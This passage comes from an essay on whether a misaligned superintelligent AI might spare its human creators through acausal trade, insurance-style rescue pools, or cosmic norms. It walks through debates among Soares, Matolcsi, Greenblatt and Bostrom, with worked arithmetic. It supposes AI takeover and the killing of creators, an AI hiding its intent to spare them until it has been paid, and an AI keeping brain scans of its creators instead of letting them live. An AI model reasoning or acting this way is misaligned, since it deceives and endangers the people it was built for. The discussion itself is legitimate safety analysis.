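Matolcsi answered that the buyers could be any civilization similar enough to ours that our willingness to trade is evidence of theirs. That includes civilizations that diverged from ours 200 years ago, not just branches that split off today. He also found the figure implausibly low for anyone who works on AI safety. Greenblatt made the same point with an example. Suppose that without Soares the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one in 10 billion, and that a single quantum event could have determined whether he was born. Small chance events would then change the odds of a takeover by far more than one part in 4 × 10²².

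Soares replied that his figure marked the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, and wasn't meant as an estimate. He agreed that branches which split off 50 years ago would do better. But most of the people who would feel that they were saving themselves are dead. The people in those older branches would be less closely related to us and would have many more lost populations to consider helping, so they would have little reason to choose us.

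We can work out how rare success would have to be. Let h be the fraction of comparable civilizations that succeed, and L the share of its resources that each misaligned AI gives up. If all the civilizations are the same size, each successful one must pay at least

L·(1 − h)/h

With L at a hundred-millionth, this is nine parts in 100 million when h is 10%, and 1% of everything when h is one in a million. If h is one in 10 billion, even a month's delay would take about a sixth of what the survivors own (own arithmetic). Soares's objection is therefore strong if buyers must be close relatives of the people they rescue, but weak if any evolved species will do. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thought the trade would still take fairly few resources if the true share were a thousandth.

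Readers called this second version an insurance pool, in which species that succeed rescue the ones that fail. Soares expected high premiums, because many members would fail for the same reasons. He also thought humans would deserve little credit for such a rescue. He compared them to a child who sees a fireman carry someone out of a burning building and says he would do the same, though the child's resolve isn't what saved anyone. Matolcsi thought the comparison unfair if the rescuers were genetic copies of people alive now, since their decisions would correlate quite strongly with ours.

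Soares guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so humans who had succeeded might also want to keep everything for themselves. They would have rivals too, since an AI that wants staples could offer the crystal-making AI some crystal in return for staples, and might offer more than anyone who wanted it to spare its creators. Matolcsi thought it enough that some people would obviously make the trade, since they could use their own share without asking the rest. He added that anyone who refused to set aside a billionth of the future for this purpose should stop warning parents that AI will kill their children.

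It is harder to know whether people would still want to keep their side of the trade once they were safe. Matolcsi feared that in a million years he might look at ten good planets and decide that his earlier fears no longer mattered, so he wanted to promise now. One reader compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books, a vow that nothing forces the adult to keep. But the AI needs only a good enough chance of a large enough reward, not certainty.

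After further private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew his argument that buyers could not work out which lost civilizations had really existed and would waste most of their resources on imaginary ones. He accepted that they could wait for a species to evolve nearby and watch it build a misaligned AI. But in that case they could visit the AI and offer it stars for its creators, without any simulation. Soares thinks this kind of sale to local aliens is the best way to picture the idea. The AI might sell only stored scans of its creators' brains, and the aliens might want them for reasons the creators would hate. He conceded that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation was "not vanishingly small".

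### Why the trade looks poor on the linear view

Matolcsi admits that his proposal is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, because it loses ten planets in one world and gains one in another. Bargaining can't fix this if crystal is linear in resources, because the AI will only accept if it expects to receive at least as many planets as it gives up, and a linear longtermist will only agree on the same terms. The best they can do is an even trade, from which neither gains.

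The terms get much worse when the AI's loss comes from delay. To compensate it for a month's delay, buyers would have to hand over about 30 billion stars' worth of resources, and the creators might get one solar system (own arithmetic). A linear longtermist would rather fill those 30 billion stars with good lives. Someone with the person-centred view would be giving up a tiny part of what they own to save a living species. Bostrom points out that humans would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of 100. People with that preference have something to gain by giving resources to an AI that values each extra galaxy as much as the last.

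A linear longtermist might still want to trade with the AI if it planned to fill its region with suffering, because persuading it to stop could be worth far more than the survival of its creators. Matolcsi suggests that humans might offer quite a lot to prevent that suffering.

One of his readers described these trades as a multiplier on success, because humans can only offer resources they gained by solving alignment somewhere. If nobody solves it anywhere, there are no aligned parties to make the trades. For a linear longtermist, the multiplier is below one, since each rescue leaves less of the universe controlled by agents with good values.

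### Counting each rescue once

Care and trade can both lead an AI to spare its creators, so adding their effects together can count the same survivors twice. Greenblatt's 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have some motive to keep humans alive already includes compensation from others, so adding more for trade would double-count it. Suppose instead that care alone would lead 60% of AIs to spare their creators, and trade alone would also lead 60% to do so. If the two are independent, 84% of AIs would spare their creators, and trade would add only 24 percentage points to the effect of care (own arithmetic).

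Trade also achieves less as care becomes more common. If 6,500 of the 7,000 kind AIs in the table care enough to spare their creators without any agreement, only 500 species are still in danger. Saving all 500 would be worth 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to each of the remaining AIs, half of what each would have to give up, so the agreement fails even though those species still need it (own arithmetic).

Aligned buyers have a similar problem. If 80% of misaligned AIs would spare their creators anyway, buyers who can't tell which ones must trade with five AIs for each additional species they save. At ten planets per AI, that is 50 planets per species (own arithmetic). An AI that would spare its creators anyway would also have a reason to hide this until it had received the planets.

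When an aligned successor gives up ten planets so that another species can keep one, the total that evolved species control falls by nine planets. Counting the planet kept without subtracting the ten given up would make the trade look like a gain in longtermist value.

### Could sparing creators become a norm?

Thousands of AIs would struggle to reach a joint policy if each had to study every other. Some people who think about acausal trade expect civilizations to look for norms instead, by working out which rules most others would endorse on reflection. This takes much less computation than simulating each possible partner.

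A likely candidate is a rule against crossing others' boundaries without consent, whether the boundary is a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Very different minds could arrive at this rule separately, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste in music or crystal. It would protect both the creators and the smelters on their own planets. But its supporters don't expect AIs to discover and obey it automatically. Humans have long had similar rules and often break them.

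Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms. Its members might come to want the same things as they matured, or might model one another's choices and settle on rules that suit them all. He argues that we would have prudential and moral reasons to follow those norms and to build AIs that do.

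Bostrom doesn't claim that the rules would protect creators, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. If the host's members became alike because their training went wrong in the same way, they may share a love of crystal rather than any care for creators. If they bargain, the result will reflect who has power. Suppose that most of them are misaligned AIs that killed their creators early on. They would gain nothing from a rule against killing creators unless they were kind to strangers. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow norms for prudential reasons, but notes that they may follow moral ones only if they have moral motives.

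The host's method of counting votes would also matter. The possibilities Bostrom lists include one vote per civilization and one vote per unit of energy. Under the first rule, creators with 32 solar systems would have as much say as their AI if they counted as a separate civilization. Under the second, the AI would have more than a billion billion times as many votes as they would (own arithmetic).

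A later critique on the same forum pointed out that the idea of cosmic norms depends on five assumptions. Advanced civilizations must be rational in a sense we would recognize, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about a third. At 50% each, it is about 3% (own arithmetic). Some civilizations might prefer to hide, or to lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy.

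Neighbours that meet physically could enforce a rule, but they would have trouble checking this one, because they would meet at the edges of their regions and the creators' planet might be billions of light-years inside. A much stronger neighbour could impose its wishes, but through domination rather than a norm.

The AI also has to decide in its first months what to do about its creators, probably long before it meets other civilizations or knows what their norms are. It could scan its creators' brains and store the records, which would take far fewer resources than slowing down its industry to spare them. If it later found that other civilizations valued its creators, it could revive them or sell the scans. The possibility of a norm of protecting creators might therefore persuade an AI to keep a copy of them but not to let them live.
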